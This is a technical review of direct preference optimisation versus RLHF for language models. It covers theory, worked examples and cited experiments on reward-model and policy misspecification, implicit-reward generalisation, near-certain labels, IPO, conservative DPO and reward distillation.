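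These are large gains, but the experiments don't establish what causes them. UltraFeedback's labels measure general answer quality, so a drop in exam scores is not necessarily the drop in expected reward that the theory predicts. In the MMLU-Pro runs, the correct answer is always preferred, which no finite Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce.

Another experiment varied how much of the network was trainable, from the last layer alone to all of it, with 20 random seeds per setting. The theory predicts that AuxDPO helps most when the policy class is smallest. Gopalan and colleagues report large advantages when they trained only the last layer or a small low-rank adapter, which fits the prediction. AuxDPO also led by 12 points when every weight was trainable, which is harder to attribute to a lack of capacity.

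AuxDPO is meant to bring DPO closer to the RLHF solution, but none of the comparisons includes an RLHF run. They also leave out DPO with random or freely trained offsets, which would show whether the null-space penalty matters. AuxDPO also uses more memory than DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

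## DPO compared with training a separate reward model

RLHF uses a reward model and a policy. The reward model may be too limited to represent the true reward, and the policy may be too limited to represent the optimal one. In the previous section's examples, RLHF had an accurate reward and a restricted policy, the combination that favours it most. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also covers the other combinations, and compares RLHF and DPO in each by J, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

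The comparison first assumes exact optimisation, which means unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on pairs drawn independently from the reference policy, and an optimiser that always finds the minimum. The reward class is the set of reward functions that RLHF's reward model can represent. Below, a reward class is "adequate" if it contains the true reward, a policy class is "adequate" if it contains π\*, and either class is "weak" otherwise.

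### Five cases with unlimited data

The main example has three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. Every reward function in a weak reward class scores the third response exactly halfway between the other two. The implicit rewards of a weak policy class have the same restriction. The last two columns of the table give J for this example at β = 0.1.

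| Reward class | Policy class | General result | RLHF | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate | Adequate | Tie at the highest possible J | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Adequate | Weak | RLHF at least as good | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Weak | Adequate | DPO at least as good | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Weak | Weak, matching the reward class | Tie | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weak | Weak, not matching | Either can win | – | – |

In the second row, the available policies are (e^(x/2), e^(−x/2), 1) divided by their sum, where x can be any number. Labellers prefer each good response (the first two) to the bad one (the third) 73% of the time. Comparisons of the first and third responses push x up, and comparisons of the second and third push it down equally hard, so DPO stays at x = 0, the reference policy, whatever β is. The bad response loses probability as x moves away from zero in either direction, so maximizing J at β = 0.1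 takes RLHF to about x = 20 or x = −20, where the policy produces the same good response almost every time.

The local analysis by Gopalan and colleagues suggested that sampling pairs from the reference policy brings DPO close to RLHF. That analysis assumed a large β, and the example is consistent with it because RLHF also stays at the reference policy once β exceeds 1/3. At the smaller values that practitioners use, sampling from the reference policy doesn't keep DPO close to RLHF.

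In the third row, the reward class is weak and DPO does better than RLHF. The best fit within the reward class gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and returns the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model and recovers π\*, which splits almost all its probability between the two good responses. A weak reward class is a realistic possibility. Shi and colleagues point to an early OpenAI RLHF system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

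The examples behind the last row are artificial. In one, RLHF beats DPO with a smaller reward class, but that class contains only one function, so the reward model has nothing to learn. The function wrongly ranks the first response above the second, and RLHF gains (0.73 against 0.67) only because any move away from x = 0 helps. In another, DPO beats RLHF even though RLHF has the larger reward class, but the difference in J is only about 0.000005. The examples rule out a general ordering, but they don't show how large the differences are in practice.

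### Why matching classes tie

The reward model and policy classes match when every reward function that the reward model can represent is equivalent to the implicit reward of some available policy, and vice versa. The argument that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made for unrestricted policies then also applies. DPO and RLHF fit the same functions to the same labels with the same loss, and RLHF's second stage returns the policy whose implicit reward is equivalent to the one fitted in the first stage.

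Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had already proved a version of this result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They define an implicit reward as the policy's log-probability, without subtracting the reference policy's log-probability. Including the reference policy makes the two sets of functions differ, so for ordinary DPO they also assume that the policy class contains the unrestricted optimum. Shi and colleagues include the reference policy in the definition of the matching class and don't need this assumption.

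The tie requires exact optimisation, but the labels don't have to be numerous or accurate. If the classes match, a small or biased dataset misleads both methods in the same way. Swamy and colleagues also argue from information theory that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training labels do, and that sampling new responses from the policy adds none.

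### What online DPO can repair

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Online DPO draws new response pairs from the current policy during training and has them labelled. In the theory of Shi and colleagues, these labels reflect the true preferences.

A calculation in their appendix shows why this might help. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of J is the same as that of

−E[ ( (r(y) − r(y′)) − (r̂_θ(y) − r̂_θ(y′)) )² ]

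where y and y′ are independent samples from the current policy, and the gradient ignores the effect of θ on the sampling. For RLHF with the true reward, the least-squares fit from the local analysis therefore holds at any β, but on responses from the current policy instead of the reference policy. Ordinary DPO differs in two ways. It uses other pairs, and its logistic loss gives less weight to errors on pairs with a large difference in reward, where the logistic curve is flat.

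Online DPO removes the first difference. The PILAF sampling scheme approximately removes the second by drawing pairs with a large predicted reward difference more often. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no predicted reward difference is off by more than 0.5, the remaining distortion in each pair's weight is at most 32%. This bound grows very quickly with the scale of the rewards. For rewards of up to 12 and errors of the same size, it exceeds ten billion, which is too large to be useful.

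When the policy class is weak, the correction never becomes exact, however long training lasts. Shi and colleagues show this numerically with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1 and x limited to between −4 and 4. Offline DPO and online DPO with PILAF both stay at x = 0, where J is 8.0, while RLHF moves to the edge of the range, where J is 9.9.

Changing the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 gives the opposite result for a reward class that matches the policy class. Offline DPO and RLHF both stop at x = 1.5, with J = 15.6, because labels that favour the second response over the third keep x low. Online DPO reaches x = 4, with J = 20.3, because the policy produces the second response less often as x rises, which makes those labels rare. The comparison is unequal because online DPO receives true labels on new pairs, while RLHF relies on a reward model fitted once to the old pairs. RLHF might also improve if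 it refitted its reward model to the new labels.

### A gap where the theory predicts a tie

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two methods tie in practice by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss in both versions to rule out differences between optimisers. The offline version trained directly on the human-labelled pairs. For the two-stage version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. This is also a form of online DPO, but the reward model supplies the labels, so it uses no new human judgements.

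The two-stage version had a higher win rate in GPT-4o evaluations, with the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. A round of two-stage training also improved policies already trained with offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, although it should have helped if extra samples simply made optimisation easier. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, they rebuilt the dataset using only summaries from the starting policy, labelled by GPT-4o. A two-stage round still improved the offline DPO policy.

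They also compared three kinds of reward model built on the same network. The first had an extra layer that outputs a single score for the whole summary. The second used the sum of token log-probabilities, and the third used DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. The first was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the second and then the third. When they used each model to pick the best of N sampled summaries, the ranking was the same for large N.

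"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proposes that RLHF can outperform DPO because a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that is optimal for it, just as checking a solution can be easier than finding one. If simple reward functions can be learned from fewer labels, RLHF only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. The paper proves that, when the policy class can represent the resulting optimum, RLHF with a restricted reward class gives the same answer as maximum likelihood over the policies that are optimal for those rewards.

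As evidence that rewards are simple in this task, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. This fits the hypothesis, but noisy labels or a small dataset could also keep larger reward models from doing better.

The experiment is consistent with the tie theorem. A network with a score layer and a network that sums log-probabilities start from the same weights, but they represent different sets of functions, and gradient descent may affect them differently. The gap shows that the theorem's main assumption describes real reward models poorly, but leaves open how the two kinds differ.

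### Why a policy needs a value function

One difference is that a reward model scores finished responses, while a language model has to choose each token before it knows what will follow. For a response made of two tokens, a and then b, the optimal probability of the first token satisfies

π\*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · E[exp(r(a,b)/β)]

where the average is over second tokens b that the reference policy would produce after a. β times the logarithm of this average is the soft value of starting with a. For longer responses, the same formula applies recursively from the last token back to the first.

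Suppose the reward r is 2 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise, and β = 1. The reference policy produces a good second token 50% of the time after the first token A, but only 10% of the time after B. The average of exp(r/β) is then 4.19 after A and 1.64 after B, so the optimal policy's ratio of A's probability to B's is 2.6 times the reference policy's. Although the reward doesn't depend on the first token, the policy still has to learn which first tokens are more likely to be followed by a good second token.

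Shi and colleagues conclude that the policy's function is harder to represent than the reward model's, and that a policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. However, RLHF's final policy has to encode the same values as DPO's. RLHF can learn these values from as many generated and scored responses as the available compute allows, while DPO has to infer them from the labelled pairs.

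### The two-token task

To turn this into a difference in how much data each method needs, Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses. Each first token a has a list of d numerical features, ψ(a). The reward has two parts:

- a weighted sum of the first token's features, in which only k of the d weights are nonzero, with k much smaller than d;
- a score for the second token, which also includes a weighted sum of the first token's features. Here the weights, r_dense, are mostly nonzero.

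Both methods are given the weights for the second token's features and have to learn only the weights for the first token's. For the reward model, the second part of the reward is already accounted for, so it has to learn only k nonzero weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty) exploits this sparsity.

The policy can't use the second part in the same way, because it turns second-token scores into probabilities that sum to one for each first token. This cancels anything in those scores that depends only on the first token. The dense part therefore has to reappear in the policy's choice of first token, as part of that token's soft value, so the weights DPO has to learn are no longer sparse.

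With n labelled pairs, Theorem 10 bounds the mean squared error in reward differences on the dataset. The error is at most of order √(k log d / n) for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, leaving out all constants, these give:

| Labelled pairs | Reward model, upper bound | DPO, lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
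| 1,000,000 | 0.0096 | 0.010 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |

The bounds separate the two methods only while n is well below d²/(k log d), which is about 1.1 million here. The theorem also requires n to be at least of order d, so the proven advantage covers roughly ten thousand to a million pairs. DPO does not overtake the reward model beyond that point, since the reward model's figure is an upper bound on its error and DPO's is a lower bound. The reward model could instead be trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, without the sparsity penalty, which another lemma in the paper shows gives an error of order d/n.

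Theorem 11 extends the comparison to J. RLHF's shortfall is at most of order (k log d / n)^(1/4) and DPO's is at least of order d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the geometry of the data. Ignoring those factors, the bounds now cross at only about 48,000 pairs. The fourth-root bound is probably loose, because J falls short of its maximum by β KL(π ‖ π\*), which near the optimum grows with the square of the error in reward differences, whereas the proof uses the error itself.

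The formal theorem goes too far in applying the lower bound to "any estimator" for DPO. Both methods have access to the features, which reveal r_dense, so one could run DPO with a penalty that pulls its weights towards r_dense instead of zero. The remaining difference has only k nonzero entries, so the lemma that gives the reward model its rate would give DPO the same rate. Standard DPO has no such penalty, so the disadvantage in the theorem is real, but it comes from the assumptions about the weights built into the training procedure, not from a lack of information in the labels.

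### An earlier comparison of sample sizes

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had compared the two methods in a simpler setting, where each response is scored as a whole. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and the log of the policy is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d_P features. The paper measures performance by expected reward, without the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues restate its results as a statistical error of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

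By these rates, RLHF does better on small datasets and DPO does better on large ones. With 10,000 features for each and β = 0.1, the rates are equal at a million pairs. Nika and colleagues also point out that setting β close to zero increases DPO's statistical error but not RLHF's, because DPO's rate contains 1/β.

However, the tie theorem casts doubt on the crossing point. If the reward, the policy and the reference policy all use the same features, the reward and policy classes match, and both methods return the same policy from every dataset. Their errors are then equal, so the difference between the rates must come from the proofs. Shi and colleagues likewise say that the methods need the same amount of data in this setting. The comparison is more informative when the reward has fewer features than the policy, because RLHF then fits its labels with a smaller class.

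Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the reward class can't represent the true reward but the policy class still contains the optimal policy. RLHF then has a constant extra error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can reduce the corresponding term by adjusting β. This agrees with the third row of the table of cases.

### How implicit rewards generalise

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that, in initial results, DPO policies seemed to generalise about as well as PPO ones, and called for a more comprehensive study. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin and colleagues (2024) later compared the reward models rather than the policies. They found that DPO's implicit reward generalised less well than a separately trained reward model when the test data differed from the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct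 Preference Optimization* (2024) presents this as a general weakness of DPO under distribution shift.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why DPO's implicit rewards can be less accurate than a separate reward model, and found that the cause depends on the kind of distribution shift. They first argue against the explanation that the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They show that, for an implicit reward to score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct responses need not rise by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. A model that starts with a one-in-10^30 chance of a correct response could therefore rank responses perfectly and still almost never produce a correct one.

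One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such a cycle is easy to check but generally thought to be hard to find. Pythia-1B was trained to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. The implicit reward model was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit reward model on 98.0%, even though the implicit reward model never generated a valid cycle.

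This result does not fit Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, which predicts that explicit reward models do better on this kind of task. However, it comes from a single synthetic test in which both models scored near the maximum. The soft values are also easy to learn in this case, because when correct responses remain very rare, almost every partial response has a soft value close to zero, and the policy has little to learn about which beginnings are promising.

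Razin and colleagues' own explanation is about how one training step affects responses outside the training set. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 10%, and "Yes" is labeled as better than "No". If only the model's output layer is trainable, the step raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount, c. The scores of the other two words don't change, but their probabilities do, because all four must sum to one. The log-probability of "Yes" rises by 0.6c and that of "No" falls by 1.4c. Those of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by 0.4c, so the model doesn't learn which of these two is better.

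Unlike DPO, an explicit reward model scores a response by multiplying the network's internal representation of the whole response by a vector of weights. A training step on a pair where "Yes" is preferred to "No" raises the score of any response whose representation is closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No". If the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes", the model will score "Sure" above "Nope" without having seen either word in training.

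Theorem 2 makes this precise for one-word responses and fixed internal representations. On pairs of words absent from the training set, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, while the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that a suitable linear separator would. With longer responses, the effect depends on which tokens the responses share. Raising the probability of one token can lower that of another plausible token in the same position, so training can reduce the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response.

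A controlled experiment shows how strong the effect can be. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that express agreement with a statement and four that express disagreement. They trained four small models to prefer agreement, this time updating all the weights. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment is close to a worst case because the models had only eight distinct responses to learn from.

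They also trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds. They tested the reward models on the dataset's own test set, on versions of it with the responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. On the paraphrases and translations, explicit models were more accurate than implicit ones in most cases, although both kinds lost accuracy. Explicit models were also consistently better on the ordinary test set, which also contains wording the models had not seen. On mathematics and code, implicit models did about as well or better. When trained on mathematics instead, explicit models again had an advantage when only the style of the responses changed, but not on general chat or code.

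DPO's implicit reward is especially sensitive to wording, which is a narrower problem than generalising poorly to everything outside the training data. The policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so if that reward undervalues a good response because of its wording, the policy will produce that response too rarely.

### Is it the reward model or the new samples?

Unlike offline DPO, two-stage training uses a separate reward model and trains on new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) separates these two differences with a method called DP3O, which uses a reward model but no new responses. DP3O trains the reward model on the labelled pairs, then runs DPO on the same pairs with each label partly replaced by the probability that the reward model predicts.

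The experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF. A reward model based on Mistral-7B served as the true reward and was used to label the data and evaluate the results. Iterative DPO, the two-stage method in the comparison, runs three rounds of sampling and training, using an explicit reward model to choose the pairs. The win rates for Pythia 2.8B average the results against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. The last two columns show results with some of the labels flipped at random.

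| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O makes up half the difference between offline and iterative DPO, so the reward model appears to help even without new samples. Using an implicit reward model as the teacher gave worse results than using an explicit one. In the last column, where the labels are little better than random, the reward model is poor, and three rounds of optimising against it leave the policy far worse than offline DPO does.

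Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of explicit models to the size of the class being fitted. Their error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, and they argue that the implicit class can be larger because its output layer has a separate set of weights for every word in the vocabulary. In their test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit model memorised the labels completely and the explicit one stayed at chance. This is good evidence that implicit models fit noise more readily under the same training settings, but weaker evidence that their class is larger, because an explicit model with billions of weights and a single output could probably memorise the labels too if it trained for longer.

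### Experiments with GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. To create a weak policy class, they froze the first half of the network's layers. To create a weak reward class, they trained only the output layer and the last block of the reward model. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

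The results matched the table of cases. RLHF did better with an accurate reward and a restricted policy, and DPO did better with a restricted reward model and a fully trainable policy. When both were restricted, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to their weak reward model. When both model classes were adequate, RLHF's advantage grew as the reward multiplier increased from 0.4 to 1 to 4, as the bound on online DPO's distortion suggests.

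These comparisons use online DPO with exact preference probabilities from the true reward. When the reward model is weak, DPO therefore has better information than RLHF, as well as one fewer model to fit. Instead of using PPO, the RLHF runs minimised the squared error between reward differences and implicit reward differences on the policy's own samples. With an accurate reward, the experiment therefore compares a squared loss with a logistic one on the same kind of data. Freezing layers shrinks the model class, but nobody can check whether the full network contains π\* or whether the half-frozen one excludes it.

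A separate experiment compared reward learning on 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, with one set of labels for overall quality and another for safety. The explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, particularly on the smaller datasets. The two-token theorem predicts a difference in this direction. Razin and colleagues' account, which involves neither sparsity nor value functions, also predicts it, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

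Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and cite larger studies in support, but they overstate how well some of these studies fit their claims. They read one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments as confirming that online DPO cannot improve much on offline DPO when the policy is misspecified, but in that experiment a further online round did improve the offline policy. They also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model, but that cannot be the whole explanation because PPO lost there even with the true reward.

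## Near-certain labels and the loss of the KL penalty

DPO relies on disagreement among labellers to keep the policy close to the reference policy, which is the purpose of the KL penalty. When all the labels on a pair agree, nothing in the loss limits how far the policy moves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the KL penalty then has no effect on the optimum, however large β is.

If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the preference probability is 1, which the Bradley-Terry model reaches only in the limit of an infinite reward gap Δr. The optimal policy adds Δr/β to the reference policy's log-ratio of y_w to y_l, so an infinite gap gives y_l zero probability for any finite β. Near-certain preferences have a smaller effect because log-odds grow slowly as the probability approaches 1. At β = 10, 99% agreement adds 0.46 to the log-ratio and 99.99% adds 0.92. At β = 0.1, they add 46 and 92.

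A response that everybody rejects does not necessarily deserve to disappear, because agreement also depends on how carefully people judge. Careful labellers might all prefer a summary that is only slightly better than its rival. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models this with a noise scale s for the labellers. If λ is the intended weight of the KL penalty, the correct coefficient in the DPO loss is β = λ/s, and the usual derivation sets s to 1. With λ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, 99% agreement reflects a reward gap of only 0.46, and the log-ratio should rise by 4.6. Running DPO with β = 0.1 raises it by 46. A larger β corrects this unless agreement is total, in which case no finite β is large enough.

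### Certainty produced by small samples

Total agreement on a pair is very common in preference datasets, even though it is rare among people. If 80% of labellers prefer y_w, two labels on the pair agree 68% of the time, and all five of five labels agree 33% of the time. With one label per pair, as is usual, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%, and in this example it favours the less popular response for one pair in five.

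*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20–40% of preference labels to be incorrect or ambiguous. If that range is roughly the share of people who would choose the other response, the true log-odds are between 0.4 and 1.4, and at β = 0.1 the log-ratio should rise by 4 to 14, whereas fitting a single label per pair exactly would require an infinite rise.

DPO also gives the most weight to labels that contradict its implicit reward, and once the policy has learned the right order, those are the wrong labels. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace et al., 2024) warns that DPO therefore makes its strongest updates on mislabelled pairs. When each pair has only one label, there are no correct labels on the same pair to offset a wrong one.

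Pooling evidence across similar pairs could correct this, but a network that can fit each pair separately doesn't have to pool. Zhang and colleagues' implicit reward model could fit pairs this way, since it memorised even random labels.

Some theoretical work rules out this problem by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) develops finite-sample guarantees for a pessimistic form of DPO, but it considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the loss attains its minimum.

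### Unbounded implicit rewards

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze the extreme case where each pair has one label, no response appears in two pairs, and every response has its own parameter. They prove (Proposition 1) that, for any β, minimizing the DPO loss drives the implicit reward gap of every pair to infinity. The loss approaches zero as the gaps grow but never reaches it, so it has no minimum.

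Even when pairs overlap, the DPO loss has a minimum at finite rewards only if a chain of wins leads from the loser of each comparison back to its winner. If a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each, no such chain exists, and DPO puts all its probability on a. If c beats a instead, the three results form a cycle, and DPO stays at the reference policy.

According to a corollary, the policies that reach this limit give zero probability to every dispreferred response and a positive, but possibly tiny, probability to every preferred one. For example, a policy that produces the preferred responses once in a billion samples, and otherwise generates text that appears nowhere in the data, has a perfect DPO loss.

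The corollary shows that the loss permits such policies, but not that training reaches them. In the setting of the proof, where the policy is a softmax over the parameters, gradient descent from the reference policy does not reach them. Each step raises the scores of preferred responses, lowers those of dispreferred ones and leaves the rest unchanged, so the preferred responses gain probability. The harmful outcome can occur only if several responses share weights.

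Fisch and colleagues also say that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change the destination. That is correct, but the speed matters a great deal in practice. For one pair with a unanimous label and a separate score for each response, the log-ratio rises by roughly log(2β²t)/β, where t is the number of gradient steps times the learning rate:

| β | Rise in log-ratio at t = 10,000 | Rise at t = 1,000,000 |
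| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 53 | 99 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

At β = 10, training a hundred times longer hardly moves the policy. This fits an experiment in *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), which ran DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from the same checkpoint as Zephyr-7B. Larger values of β gave smaller divergences from the reference policy, estimated by sampling 32 responses to each test prompt. So β does restrain DPO on hard labels, but only when training is limited. The proof that β is the weight of a KL penalty doesn't cover that kind of restraint.

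### ΨPO and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the failure to the way DPO values a preference probability. Their general objective, ΨPO, is

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the responses for comparison, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The weight τ plays the role of β. As in RLHF, the best policy tilts the reference policy, now by the average of Ψ:

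π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] / τ )

Choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) turns each preference probability into its log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response's average log-odds against μ is its reward minus a constant, so this choice gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This Ψ is also unbounded. Raising a response's win probability from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ by 2.3, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90% does.

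Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward is then a response's average win rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The log-ratio of any two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy therefore differs from its value under the reference policy by at most 1/τ.

To get a loss that needs only labelled pairs, write h for the change in the log-ratio, δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref). For a pair drawn independently from μ, IPO fits h to 1/τ if the first response won and to 0 if it lost. Using each pair in both orders gives

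½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ]

which equals (h − 1/(2τ))² up to a constant. Training therefore pulls the log-ratio of every labelled pair to a fixed distance, 1/(2τ), above its reference value. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again if h goes past the target.

Consider a prompt with just two responses, both equally likely under μ. If a share p of labellers prefer the first, DPO changes the log-ratio by log(p/(1 − p))/β and IPO changes it by (p − ½)/τ. For nearly even splits the two agree when β = 4τ, so the table uses β = 0.4 and τ = 0.1:

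| Labellers who prefer the first response | DPO: change in log-ratio | IPO: change in log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 17.3 | 5.0 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

If the reference policy is uniform and the labels are unanimous, IPO gives the first response a probability of 99.3%. Raising τ to 1 reduces this to 62%, and raising it to 10 reduces it to 51%. DPO gives it a probability of 100% at every β.

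IPO's target is finite, but with one label per pair it does not reflect how strong the preference is. The target is a change of 5.0 whether 60% or 99% of people would have agreed with the label, and −5.0 if the label is wrong.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on small problems with three or four responses and no language model. In one test, the data had one label for each pair of three responses, and the labels fit a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the top-ranked response at every value of the penalty strength τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when τ was large.

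Another of the paper's tests is less convincing. It compares four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth. The paper reports that with a KL penalty of 0.1, DPO picks the first response because the 99% preference dominates, while IPO picks the fourth. But when all pairs are sampled equally often, the DPO optimum ranks responses by average win rate, as the Borda count result showed, and the fourth response has the highest. It also has the highest average log-odds. DPO's reported choice must therefore come from uneven sampling or from the training run, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in the objective.

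Fisch and colleagues found that adding a consistent label can make IPO separate two responses less. Suppose the data show that a beats b and b beats c, and the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability. IPO then separates a from c by twice its target. Adding the result that a beats c reduces the separation to 4/3 of the target, although the new label should increase confidence in the order. This happens because IPO's loss matches its objective only when both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. The three-comparison dataset is close to that design and gives the separation that the objective requires, while the two-comparison dataset gives one that is too large. DPO under Bradley-Terry doesn't require this sampling, so IPO protects against near-certain labels but depends more on how people chose the pairs.

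### Would a separate reward model help?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that near-certain labels may affect RLHF less because its reward model underfits them. Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the policy trained on them stays closer to the reference policy. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this benefit.

With exact optimisation, RLHF has no advantage over DPO here. Its reward model minimises the same logistic loss, so its rewards diverge on the same pairs. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum therefore assumes that the reward loss has a finite minimiser. RLHF's explicit KL term does not prevent large policy changes either. If the reward model gives two responses rewards that differ by 50, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 changes their log-ratio by 500, just as DPO would with the same implicit reward.

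Any protection therefore has to come from how people train reward models in practice. Zhang and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence of such protection, since their explicit reward model did not memorise the random labels. But explicit reward models can also overfit, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) cites work on RLHF that replaces hard labels with soft ones for that reason.

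Fisch and colleagues build a remedy on the same idea. They train a reward model on the labelled pairs, then fit the policy's implicit reward to it by minimising

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β [log(π_θ(y₁)/π_θ(y₂)) − log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))] )²

This method is called reward distillation. If the reward is finite and the training pairs cover all possible responses, the policy that minimises the loss also maximises J for that reward. A reward of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other turns the loss into the IPO loss with τ = β/2. A learned reward can set a different target for each pair. The targets are always finite but can still be large. At β = 0.1, for example, a reward gap of 5 requires a change of 50 in the log-ratio.

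The main distillation experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model, the "oracle", relabelled every pair and later scored the trained policies. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. Distillation beat both DPO and IPO on sets where this share was at most half. Distillation from a single reward model also beat them where the share was above 60%. Distillation from an ensemble of five reward models with different length biases did best on the sets that favoured short summaries.

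These results show that distillation copes better with a misleading correlation, but they are weaker evidence about infinite rewards. Fisch and colleagues also tested a version of DPO with an added KL term, which in their simplified analysis has a finite optimum without a reward model. It did no better than the distilled versions, and they conclude that the distillation loss matters. The comparison may favour distillation because the judge was itself a reward model.

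On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where Fisch and colleagues introduced no length bias, distillation's gains over DPO nearly vanish. Against the starting policy, DPO won 64.2% of comparisons, distillation from one reward model 65.6% and distillation from the ensemble 65.8%. If diverging rewards were ruining ordinary DPO runs, a method that prevents them should have beaten DPO by more. But they chose checkpoints on a validation set, which may have stopped DPO before the rewards grew very large.

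### Soft labels and noise correction

A simpler repair changes the label. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) + ε L(y_l, y_w)

L is the DPO loss with the preferred response written first. The minimum is where the implicit reward gap equals log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Past that point the gradient changes sign, and training reduces the gap.

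Asadi and colleagues describe DPO as classification with hard labels and a cross-entropy loss, and IPO as classification with soft labels and a squared loss. IPO therefore changes both the labels and the loss, but they point out that soft labels alone keep the KL penalty from vanishing. For a pair with one label, the target log-ratio change is 22 in conservative DPO with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and the same in IPO with τ = 0.023. The squared loss affects how strongly training corrects deviations from the target and how it averages conflicting pairs, but the target can be finite without it. With hard labels, early stopping can similarly limit the log-ratio change.

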